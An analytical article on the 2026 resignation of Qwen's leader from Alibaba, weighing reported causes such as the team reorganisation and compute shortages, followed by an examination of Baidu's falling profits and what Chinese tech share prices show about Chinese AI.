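Yu Bowen, who led Qwen's post-training, resigned the same day as Lin, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Zhang's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (2026) dates his exit to 2 March. Hui Binyuan, who led the team's coding models, had left for Meta in January, although some reports listed him as leaving the same day as Lin. Several younger researchers reportedly resigned on 4 March too. Alibaba rejected descriptions of a "collective resignation", according to the headline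 of Lahiri's *Alibaba Expands Qwen AI Push, Rejects 'Collective Resignation' Claims* (2026).

Investors reacted less than some headlines suggested. Pan and Chen reported for Reuters that Alibaba's shares were down 4% that afternoon, while the Hong Kong market as a whole was down 2.8%.

Alibaba called an emergency meeting of Tongyi Lab, the division that contains Qwen, for around midday on 4 March. The company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, attended. It was still unclear whether Lin would leave, and at about 2 p.m. he told his colleagues in a social media post to keep working as planned. Wu accepted Lin's resignation in a letter on 5 March, and Lin's last day was 7 March.

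### Reported causes

LatePost gave the fullest explanation of Lin's departure. His team handled nearly every stage of building a model, including pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data, and post-training, which turns the result into a useful assistant. It also had its own infrastructure staff and worked on language, images, speech and code. Tongyi Lab planned to split the team by function and merge the parts with other groups in the lab. The plan would have left Lin managing less of the work, and it went against his view that the people responsible for the different stages should work more closely together.

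The plan's rationale was that Qwen's work overlapped with that of other teams. Qwen had expanded into images, speech and robotics, where other Tongyi Lab teams were already working. Since mid-2025 it had also been building an infrastructure team to do work that an Alibaba Cloud platform had largely done for several teams. Lin had wanted to deal with some of the overlap by bringing more people together. Cheng writes that Qwen proposed merging with the team behind Wan, Alibaba's image-generation models, and developed its own image model when the proposal failed.

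Other companies also disagree about the best structure. Caixin reports that Meta separates pre-training from post-training, while Geopolitechs says Tencent has become more integrated. Alibaba could therefore have adopted the plan for ordinary management reasons. But Lin had good reason to dislike it, since his team had produced successful models under the old arrangement.

A second reported cause is the arrival of Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on Gemini 3.0. He joined Alibaba in January and soon moved to Tongyi Lab, where he reported directly to its head, Zhou Jingren, rather than to Lin. According to Recode China AI, Lin reportedly didn't accept this arrangement easily. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, thought the trigger was a reorganisation that put a researcher from Google in charge of Qwen, but said this was unconfirmed. According to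 Cheng, Hao Zhou's formal role was still under discussion on 4 March. He was expected to take over Yu's work on post-training, which would have put him in charge of an important part of Lin's team but not all of it.

Yicai reported a third cause, competition inside Alibaba, in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026). An insider said Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University who joined Alibaba in February 2025. Hoi moved to Tongyi Lab that September to work on models that handle several kinds of input. Chinese internet companies use the term "racehorse" system for having several teams pursue the same important project so that management can see which does best. The insider expected Hao Zhou to become the next competitor.

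Rivalry with Hoi alone is a weak explanation for Lin's departure. By the insider's account, Hoi's results were disappointing while Lin's team delivered Qwen3.5, so Lin seems to have been winning. The account makes more sense if Lin's success didn't secure his position, since Alibaba had just hired another rival.

Management also had commercial doubts about Qwen. According to LatePost, some executives called Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product", and others questioned whether giving models away reduced sales of paid access. The Qwen app had not significantly narrowed ByteDance's lead during the Lunar New Year promotions. These doubts may help explain why management wanted more control over the team, though no report says they led directly to the reorganisation.

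The planned split is the best supported of these causes. LatePost and 36Kr both describe it, and Caixin cites a company source for the restructuring. Zhang says the departure was closely related to the split, but his account is so similar to LatePost's that it may not be independent. Hao Zhou's arrival also fits this explanation, because the split would have created a separate post-training group for him to lead.

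### Whether Lin chose to go

Chen Cheng, a Qwen contributor, wrote to Lin on X that he knew leaving "wasn't your choice", according to VentureBeat's *Did Alibaba just kneecap its powerful Qwen AI team*. Rumours spread that Alibaba had forced Lin out, but 36Kr confirmed that he had submitted his resignation, and LatePost reported that the resignation surprised the company. Both accounts could be accurate, since Lin may have resigned because Alibaba was taking away the job he wanted to keep.

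VentureBeat also relayed unverified accounts of the staff meeting in which the head of human resources said Alibaba could not put Lin on a pedestal or meet "irrational demands" to keep him at any cost. If those accounts are right, the company was willing to let him go once he had resigned, but they don't show that it had planned to dismiss him.

Lin has said little about why he left. His post on X gave no reason, and he didn't respond to Reuters. According to a summary by the Chinese site DoNews, he said in his 7 March farewell that he could do only this much for Qwen, had given his all to the team and the company, and wished his successors well. He sounds tired, and perhaps frustrated, in that summary, but he doesn't explain why.

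Alibaba also probably did not reorganise the team to punish Lin for the January panel. Hoi had joined a year earlier, and the overlaps between Qwen and other teams dated from 2025. Hao Zhou arrived the same month as the panel, but companies rarely recruit a senior researcher from a foreign competitor within a few weeks, so the hiring talks probably began before Lin spoke. The remarks could still have lost him some goodwill when he needed it, but there is no direct evidence of this.

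### Compute at the staff meeting

The strongest connection between the remarks and the resignation is a question about computing power that Qwen staff asked on 4 March. Liu Dayiheng, who led the team's work on reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error), spoke for his colleagues, who asked about the restructuring, Hao Zhou's arrival, the direction of the models and the allocation of resources. Some asked why outside customers, including start-ups, could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own model developers were short of chips and permission to hire.

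Zhou Jingren acknowledged the shortage. In Cheng's version, he said that the team had long worked under resource limits and that outsiders had easier access for several historical reasons. He added that the company was working on a broader plan but gave no details. Geopolitechs translates him as saying only that resources were *currently* tight. The difference matters because a recent shortage might have come from the Lunar New Year promotions, which took place after Lin's panel. Cheng's wording is probably more accurate, since Qwen insiders had told 36Kr before the meeting that limited compute had long slowed their work.

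This supports Lin's account of conditions at Alibaba. Seven weeks after the panel, other members of his team made much the same complaint in front of the chief executive, and Zhou, the executive responsible for their laboratory, didn't dispute it. The team stood to gain from asking for more resources. Zhou's admission is stronger evidence than their complaint because he had an interest in denying that he had left Alibaba's most important AI team short.

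It also shows that the shortage persisted even though Eddie Wu had ranked training first in November. According to unverified accounts that VentureBeat relayed, Wu told staff he had not known of any intentional bottleneck, and Zhou said he too had sometimes been sidelined.

Poor organisation may have made the shortage worse. According to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), Alibaba's units kept computing resources to themselves, which left utilisation at 50% during the Lunar New Year holiday. It isn't clear which machines this figure covers, and it is hard to reconcile with Wu's claim that no card on Alibaba's servers was idle, unless he was describing a later period. If much of the company's capacity was idle while Qwen's researchers waited for chips, Alibaba could have given them more without buying any or turning customers away. Lin's explanation, that delivery used up the compute, would then be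 incomplete.

The exchange provides much less evidence about the United States and China. Staff compared themselves with Alibaba's customers, not with researchers at OpenAI, and nobody gave a figure for the share of compute that went to research.

The exchange also does not establish why Lin left. He had already resigned by then, and his colleagues raised compute as one of several grievances. Liu, who spoke for them, stayed and later became head of Qwen's language models. A new plan to divide the team could more easily explain why Lin resigned that week than a shortage his whole team had endured for years.

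A shortage of compute may still have contributed to Lin's departure. Recode China AI points out that if Lin had led only one part of a divided team, he would have had fewer chips. The reorganisation would then have worsened the problem he described in January. Long-running frustration over resources could also have led Lin both to speak bluntly at the summit and to consider leaving, without the remarks causing the departure. This is the most plausible link between the two events, but it is a guess about his state of mind.

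### How Alibaba responded

Management told the meeting that it was expanding Qwen, not scaling it back. The head of human resources, Jiang Fang, said the changes would bring in more people and resources, and admitted that the company had communicated them badly. In his letter the next day, Wu promised more investment in research, faster recruitment and continued support for open models. He also announced a task force to develop foundation models faster. Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) names the task force's three coordinators as Wu, Zhou Jingren and the group's chief technology officer, Wu Zeming.

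On 16 March, Wu created Alibaba Token Hub, a business group that combined five units, including Tongyi Lab and the division that sells access to models. The group was meant to bring scattered computing resources under common management. In April, Alibaba turned Tongyi Lab into a business unit, and on 8 June it merged that unit with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which Wu runs directly, according to Futu.

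Zhou Jingren, who had overseen the plan to divide Lin's team, temporarily replaced Lin as head of Qwen. He lost direct control of the team within about three months, when Alibaba made him its first chief scientist in June and assigned him to set up a research institute. According to a DoNews commentary, his titles became grander with each change while his control over products shrank.

Qwen had no permanent head for half a year. Liu first appeared in public as its leader on 22 September, at Alibaba's annual cloud conference, according to DoNews' *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* reports that his appointment clarified the leadership after several reorganisations. Soon after Lin left, Liu was running pre-training and temporarily managing post-training and coding, so the work stayed more connected than a strict split by function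 would suggest.

Hao Zhou became head of post-training. In November Alibaba denied a report that he had left and said it would sue the publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

The departures don't seem to have caused a long interruption. One investor had told 36Kr that Qwen could fall six months to a year behind if the group left. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April, less than a month after Lin's last day, though his team had presumably done much of the work on it. The much larger Qwen3.8-Max followed in August. Nobody can say whether the later models would have been better had he stayed.

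### Whether Qwen got more compute

Qwen probably received more compute after March, but no published figure confirms it. The task force and Token Hub both gave Wu ways to move chips between departments. The size of the new models is some indirect evidence. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, about six times as many as the first Qwen3.5 model, which was released in February with 397 billion. Training it did not necessarily take six times as much compute, however, and Alibaba may already have had larger closed models.

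Liu's plans would require even more. In September he said Qwen4 was in training and that later versions would have 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. He also said a new design used in a smaller model had cut training costs by nearly 90%. If that saving holds for larger models, Alibaba could make them much larger with a much smaller increase in compute.

It is less clear that Qwen's *share* of the compute rose, and the share was closer to what staff had complained about. Alibaba Cloud said after the March reorganisation that external customers used more than 60% of the computing capacity from its own T-Head chips. That left less than 40% for all of Alibaba's own uses, including the Qwen app, shopping services and research. The company may have divided its Nvidia chips differently, and it has since begun training the next Qwen model on T-Head chips.

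### Pragmatik Labs

Lin founded his own company. Its main operating entity was registered in Shanghai on 13 May, according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026), and he announced the company as Pragmatik Labs on 12 August, Beijing time. The Chinese name refers to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in context. Lin has a degree in linguistics. The company develops AI agents for "digital and physical worlds", which could include software assistants and robots. Lin had started a robotics project at Alibaba and spoken about agents at the January summit.

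The venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG led the first investment round in Lin's new lab, and Tencent joined them. A fund financed entirely by the Shanghai city government also invested, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*. The state investment is modest evidence that Lin's public doubts about China's chances hadn't ruined his standing, although a city government eager to attract AI companies may have cared little about a dispute at Alibaba.

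TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief's Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the August round raised several hundred million dollars and valued the company at $2 billion. A second round in November valued it at $5 billion but raised only tens of millions. The new investors bought no more than about 2% of the company, so the higher valuation reflects the opinion of a few investors who risked relatively little.

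Lin probably didn't leave Alibaba to get more chips. If Pragmatik had raised $300 million and spent all of it on Nvidia's B300s at about $40,000 each, it would have the equivalent of roughly 19,000 H100s. OpenAI had more than 90 times as much compute at the end of 2025. That ratio is near the upper end of the gap Lin described in January, and paying for salaries and electricity would widen it. But a new company with no large customer base can devote nearly all its compute to research, and Lin can decide how to use it. At Alibaba, he had less control over how much compute went to research and how it was used.

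Lin's next step also makes his departure weak evidence of trouble for Chinese AI as a whole. He had offers from several large companies, according to Geopolitechs, but chose to start another Chinese laboratory. Yu Bowen joined ByteDance's Seed team, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba Aims to Become a "Token Factory" in the AI Agent Era*. Of the three senior people Alibaba lost from Qwen in early 2026, only Hui moved to an American company.

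## Baidu's 42% profit fall and what it shows

Baidu's adjusted net profit fell 42% in the last quarter of 2025, mainly because its advertising business shrank and exchange rates moved against it. Neither has much to do with a chip shortage, so the result gives Lin's argument little support. Baidu's profits stayed well below year-earlier levels through September 2026, even as customers rented far more of its computing power. The weakness of Chinese technology shares is also poor evidence about Chinese AI, because companies like Baidu and Alibaba still depend heavily on other businesses.

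### Which profit fell 42%

Baidu runs a search engine, sells cloud computing, develops the Ernie AI models and controls the video site iQIYI. It published its results on 26 February (Baidu, 2026), eight days before Semafor cited them alongside Lin's departure. The 42% fall is in adjusted net income, which leaves out share-based pay, severance, write-downs, and gains or losses on long-term investments. Under standard US accounting rules, net income fell 66%.

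| Measure (billion yuan) | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | 5.19 | 1.78 | −66% |
| Operating income | 3.92 | 1.48 | −62% |
| Adjusted net income | 6.71 | 3.91 | −42% |
| Adjusted operating income | 5.05 | 2.97 | −41% |
| Revenue | 34.12 | 32.74 | −4% |

*Baidu's Net Profit Plummets 65% in Fourth Quarter* (Dou, 2026) used the unadjusted figure, so two reports on the same quarter could differ by more than 20 percentage points and both be accurate. The adjusted figure is the better guide to Baidu's business because the unadjusted one includes 0.7 billion yuan in severance and a 0.9 billion yuan loss on the value of investments.

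However, the adjusted figure still includes exchange-rate gains and losses. Baidu gained 1.7 billion yuan from currency movements in the last quarter of 2024 and lost 1.1 billion a year later. That swing of 2.7 billion nearly equals the 2.8 billion fall in adjusted net income. Adjusted operating income also fell, by 2.1 billion, but better investment results, lower taxes and smaller items offset about 2 billion of the combined decline.

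Without the currency gains and losses, and ignoring their effect on tax, adjusted net income would have been about 5 billion yuan in both quarters, but only because investment results and lower taxes made up for weaker operations. The 41% fall in adjusted operating income, which excludes currency movements, is the fairest measure of how Baidu's business did.

### Advertising and AI

Baidu's revenue outside iQIYI fell by 1.6 billion yuan, or 6%, from a year earlier, while the direct costs of those businesses barely changed. Selling and administrative expenses for the whole company rose by 0.7 billion yuan. Baidu said these expenses had risen since the previous quarter mainly because it expected some customers not to pay.

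The lost revenue came from older businesses, mainly advertising. In 2025, Baidu's AI businesses grew 48%, from 27 billion yuan to 40 billion. Revenue from its other businesses, excluding iQIYI, fell by about 15 billion, to 62 billion. AI therefore replaced most of the lost revenue but not the lost profit, because renting out computing power costs far more than showing an advertisement next to search results.

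AI investment explains little of the quarter's fall. Research and development expenses rose only 1%, despite the severance payments. Capital spending fell 15%, to 2 billion yuan. A company spreads the cost of a server over several years through depreciation, and Baidu's depreciation was also lower than a year earlier.

Depreciation was lower partly because Baidu had taken a one-off write-down of 16.2 billion yuan on its assets in the previous quarter. In StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, management said it was retiring older equipment that no longer met its efficiency requirements as it invested faster in AI computing. The write-down didn't reduce profit in the last quarter of 2025 and probably increased it slightly, since Baidu no longer had to record depreciation on the value it had written off.

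Baidu's AI revenue grew quickly in 2025, but the new business earned less than the advertising it replaced. Semafor's description of Baidu as struggling to generate growth from its AI investments is therefore misleading for that year.

### Baidu's results since then

The pattern continued. The table combines figures from Baidu's May and August 2026 results with third-quarter figures from 新浪网's *百度Q3报* (2026) and 凤凰网's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026).

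| Quarter (billion yuan) | Advertising | AI cloud | AI applications | Adjusted net income | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 | −42% |
| January–March 2026 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 | −33% |
| April–June 2026 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −46% |
| July–September 2026 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | −36% |

In the third quarter, advertising revenue was 3.4 billion yuan lower than a year earlier and AI cloud revenue was 4 billion higher. Total revenue outside iQIYI rose 1%, but adjusted operating profit for the whole company fell from 2.2 billion yuan to 1.7 billion, based on the third-quarter figure in 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). Baidu's unadjusted profit was 1.4 billion yuan, after an 11.2 billion loss a year earlier, but this change is a misleading sign of recovery because the write-down had caused the loss.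 Morningstar's *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026) reports that analysts had expected about 1.65 billion.

On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Baidu's management predicted that margins would improve in 2026 as the AI business grew. Instead, the share of revenue left after direct costs fell from 45% in the first half of 2025 to 39% in the first half of 2026. 虎嗅网's *百度Q2营收313亿元，AI收入占比过半但净利润大幅下滑* (2026) attributes the decline to low-margin AI cloud services replacing high-margin advertising.

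AI search is one of several things hurting Baidu's advertising business. When Baidu's AI answers a question at the top of the search page, users have less reason to click on the ads below. Baidu says it has chosen to improve the service first and earn money from it later. 财新网's *百度二季度收入同比降4% AI搜索持续拖累广告业务* (2026) also identifies AI search as a drag on advertising.

Baidu's main app has also lost users, falling from 724 million a month in March 2025 to 604 million in September 2026, when ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 419 million. Baidu blames a weak economy as well, but that can't be the whole explanation. As an August commentary on 凤凰网 points out, Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% in the second quarter.

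Baidu's profit fell partly because other Chinese companies succeeded with AI and drew users away from it. If Doubao were worse, Baidu would probably have more users and sell more advertising. Semafor, however, treated the fall as a sign of trouble for Chinese AI firms in general.

### Weak profits and scarce compute

Lin described a company with more demand than its chips could meet. Baidu's main problem is instead the loss of search advertisers, whom more chips would not bring back. Revenue from its AI applications hardly changed for a year, which suggests weak demand for them, though a chip shortage could also have held back revenue.

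One part of Baidu's business does resemble Lin's description. Revenue from GPU Cloud, its AI chip rental business, rose 184% in the first quarter of 2026, 283% in the second and 191% in the third. Baidu attributed the growth to "mounting demand for public cloud-based AI computing".

Both problems can exist in the same company. Suppose, using invented margins, that a company loses 10 billion yuan of advertising revenue with a 60% gross margin and gains 10 billion yuan of cloud revenue with a 20% gross margin. Its revenue doesn't change and every server may be busy, but its gross profit falls by 4 billion yuan. Both problems can also exist across an industry, where a chip shortage may even help companies that own chips while hurting those that rent them.

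A fall in profit is a poor test of Lin's claim, because a cloud company with too few chips can charge more for each one, which should raise its margins. Alibaba's cloud results fit this. In the quarter to September 2026, the division's revenue rose 53% and its adjusted profit rose 121%, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026).

Lack of cash doesn't seem to have been Baidu's main constraint. It had $42 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, before subtracting its debts. In February it authorised up to $5 billion of share buybacks over almost three years, about three times what it spent on equipment and other capital projects in 2025. Baidu either could not get enough suitable chips or doubted that buying more would pay off. It then invested much faster, spending 11.4 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as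 much as in all of 2025.

It is harder to tell whether Baidu's customers have taken compute from its researchers. In August its chief financial officer said the company would push Ernie back into the first tier of foundation models, which implies that Ernie had fallen behind. If Lin is right, a company that rents out more and more chips would fall behind in this way. But Baidu's research expenses fell 7% in the first half of 2026, mainly because it spent less on personnel. Staff cuts may have hurt Ernie as much as any shortage of compute, and Baidu doesn't publish how it divides its chips between customers and researchers.

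### Alibaba's results

Alibaba's profits moved much more than Baidu's, even though it had more orders for computing power than it could fill. In the quarter to June 2026, its adjusted net profit fell 38%, to 20.7 billion yuan, according to its announcement, 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). Unadjusted profit fell 75%. Alibaba blamed the weaker operating result mainly on investment in technology, along with a write-down and provisions. Its cloud revenue from outside customers rose 45% that quarter.

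SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026) reports that three months later, Alibaba's unadjusted net profit was up 213%, helped by investment gains. Adjusted profit in the shopping division rose 243%, while AI applications lost more than before. Demand for Alibaba's computing power was strong in both quarters, but someone who judged its AI by total profit would have thought it was failing in August and thriving in November.

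Lin describes a company trying to obtain more compute, and Alibaba's cash flow fits that account better than Baidu's profit fall does. After capital spending, Alibaba had a cash outflow of 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter and 34.5 billion in the September quarter, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure.

### What share prices say about Chinese AI

Semafor ended its item with Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren's question about why Chinese technology shares were weak if Chinese AI was so great. *If China AI Is So Great, Why Aren't Its Tech Stocks?* (Ren, 2026) opens by crediting China with some of the world's most competitive language models and rapid adoption by manufacturers.

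The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, fell about 24% between its October high and 17 March, according to Caixin Global (2026). The publication attributes the decline partly to AI and heavy spending by technology companies, but also to tension in the Middle East, inflation and delayed US interest-rate cuts, none of which is evidence about the quality of Chinese models.

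The index also leaves out much of Chinese AI. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not publicly traded when Ren wrote, while Baidu's share price depended heavily on advertising and Alibaba's on shopping. The share prices of Zhipu and MiniMax depended more directly on AI models, and both had risen several-fold by April. In August, Zhipu's shares were still nearly nine times their offer price, while Baidu's US shares fell almost 13% after its second-quarter results.

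The contrast between Zhipu's rise and Baidu's decline shows that investors were willing to pay for Chinese AI when they could buy it without a shrinking search business attached. Neither company's results prove whether Chinese AI is strong or weak. Zhipu was losing money, and its price depended on what investors hoped it would earn many years later.

Losses are common among the leading American laboratories too. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 exceeded its projected revenue, but investors accepted this because revenue was growing quickly. Baidu, by contrast, is profitable but barely growing. On 17 November its Hong Kong shares hit a record low that valued the company at about HK$190 billion ($24 billion), well below the $41 billion it held in cash and investments before subtracting debts. Investors evidently doubted that they would benefit from that money, or expected the rest of the business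 to lose value.

Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gave a more general explanation in The Wire China in July. She argued that Chinese companies can make technical breakthroughs without profiting from them because they compete fiercely on price and can't charge much for models they give away. Her main example was a fall in Chinese technology shares during the two weeks in which Moonshot released Kimi K3.

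Two weeks of trading is weak evidence, and she also blamed a regional sell-off and growing scepticism about AI investment worldwide. Her claim about prices is only partly right, given that Zhipu, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud raised prices in 2026. Customers may be able to download a model for free, but they still need chips to run it, and many will pay someone else to run it for them.

Her argument still affects how likely a Chinese company is to lead the world, because a lab that has to keep its prices low will have less to spend on compute, even if export controls disappear.
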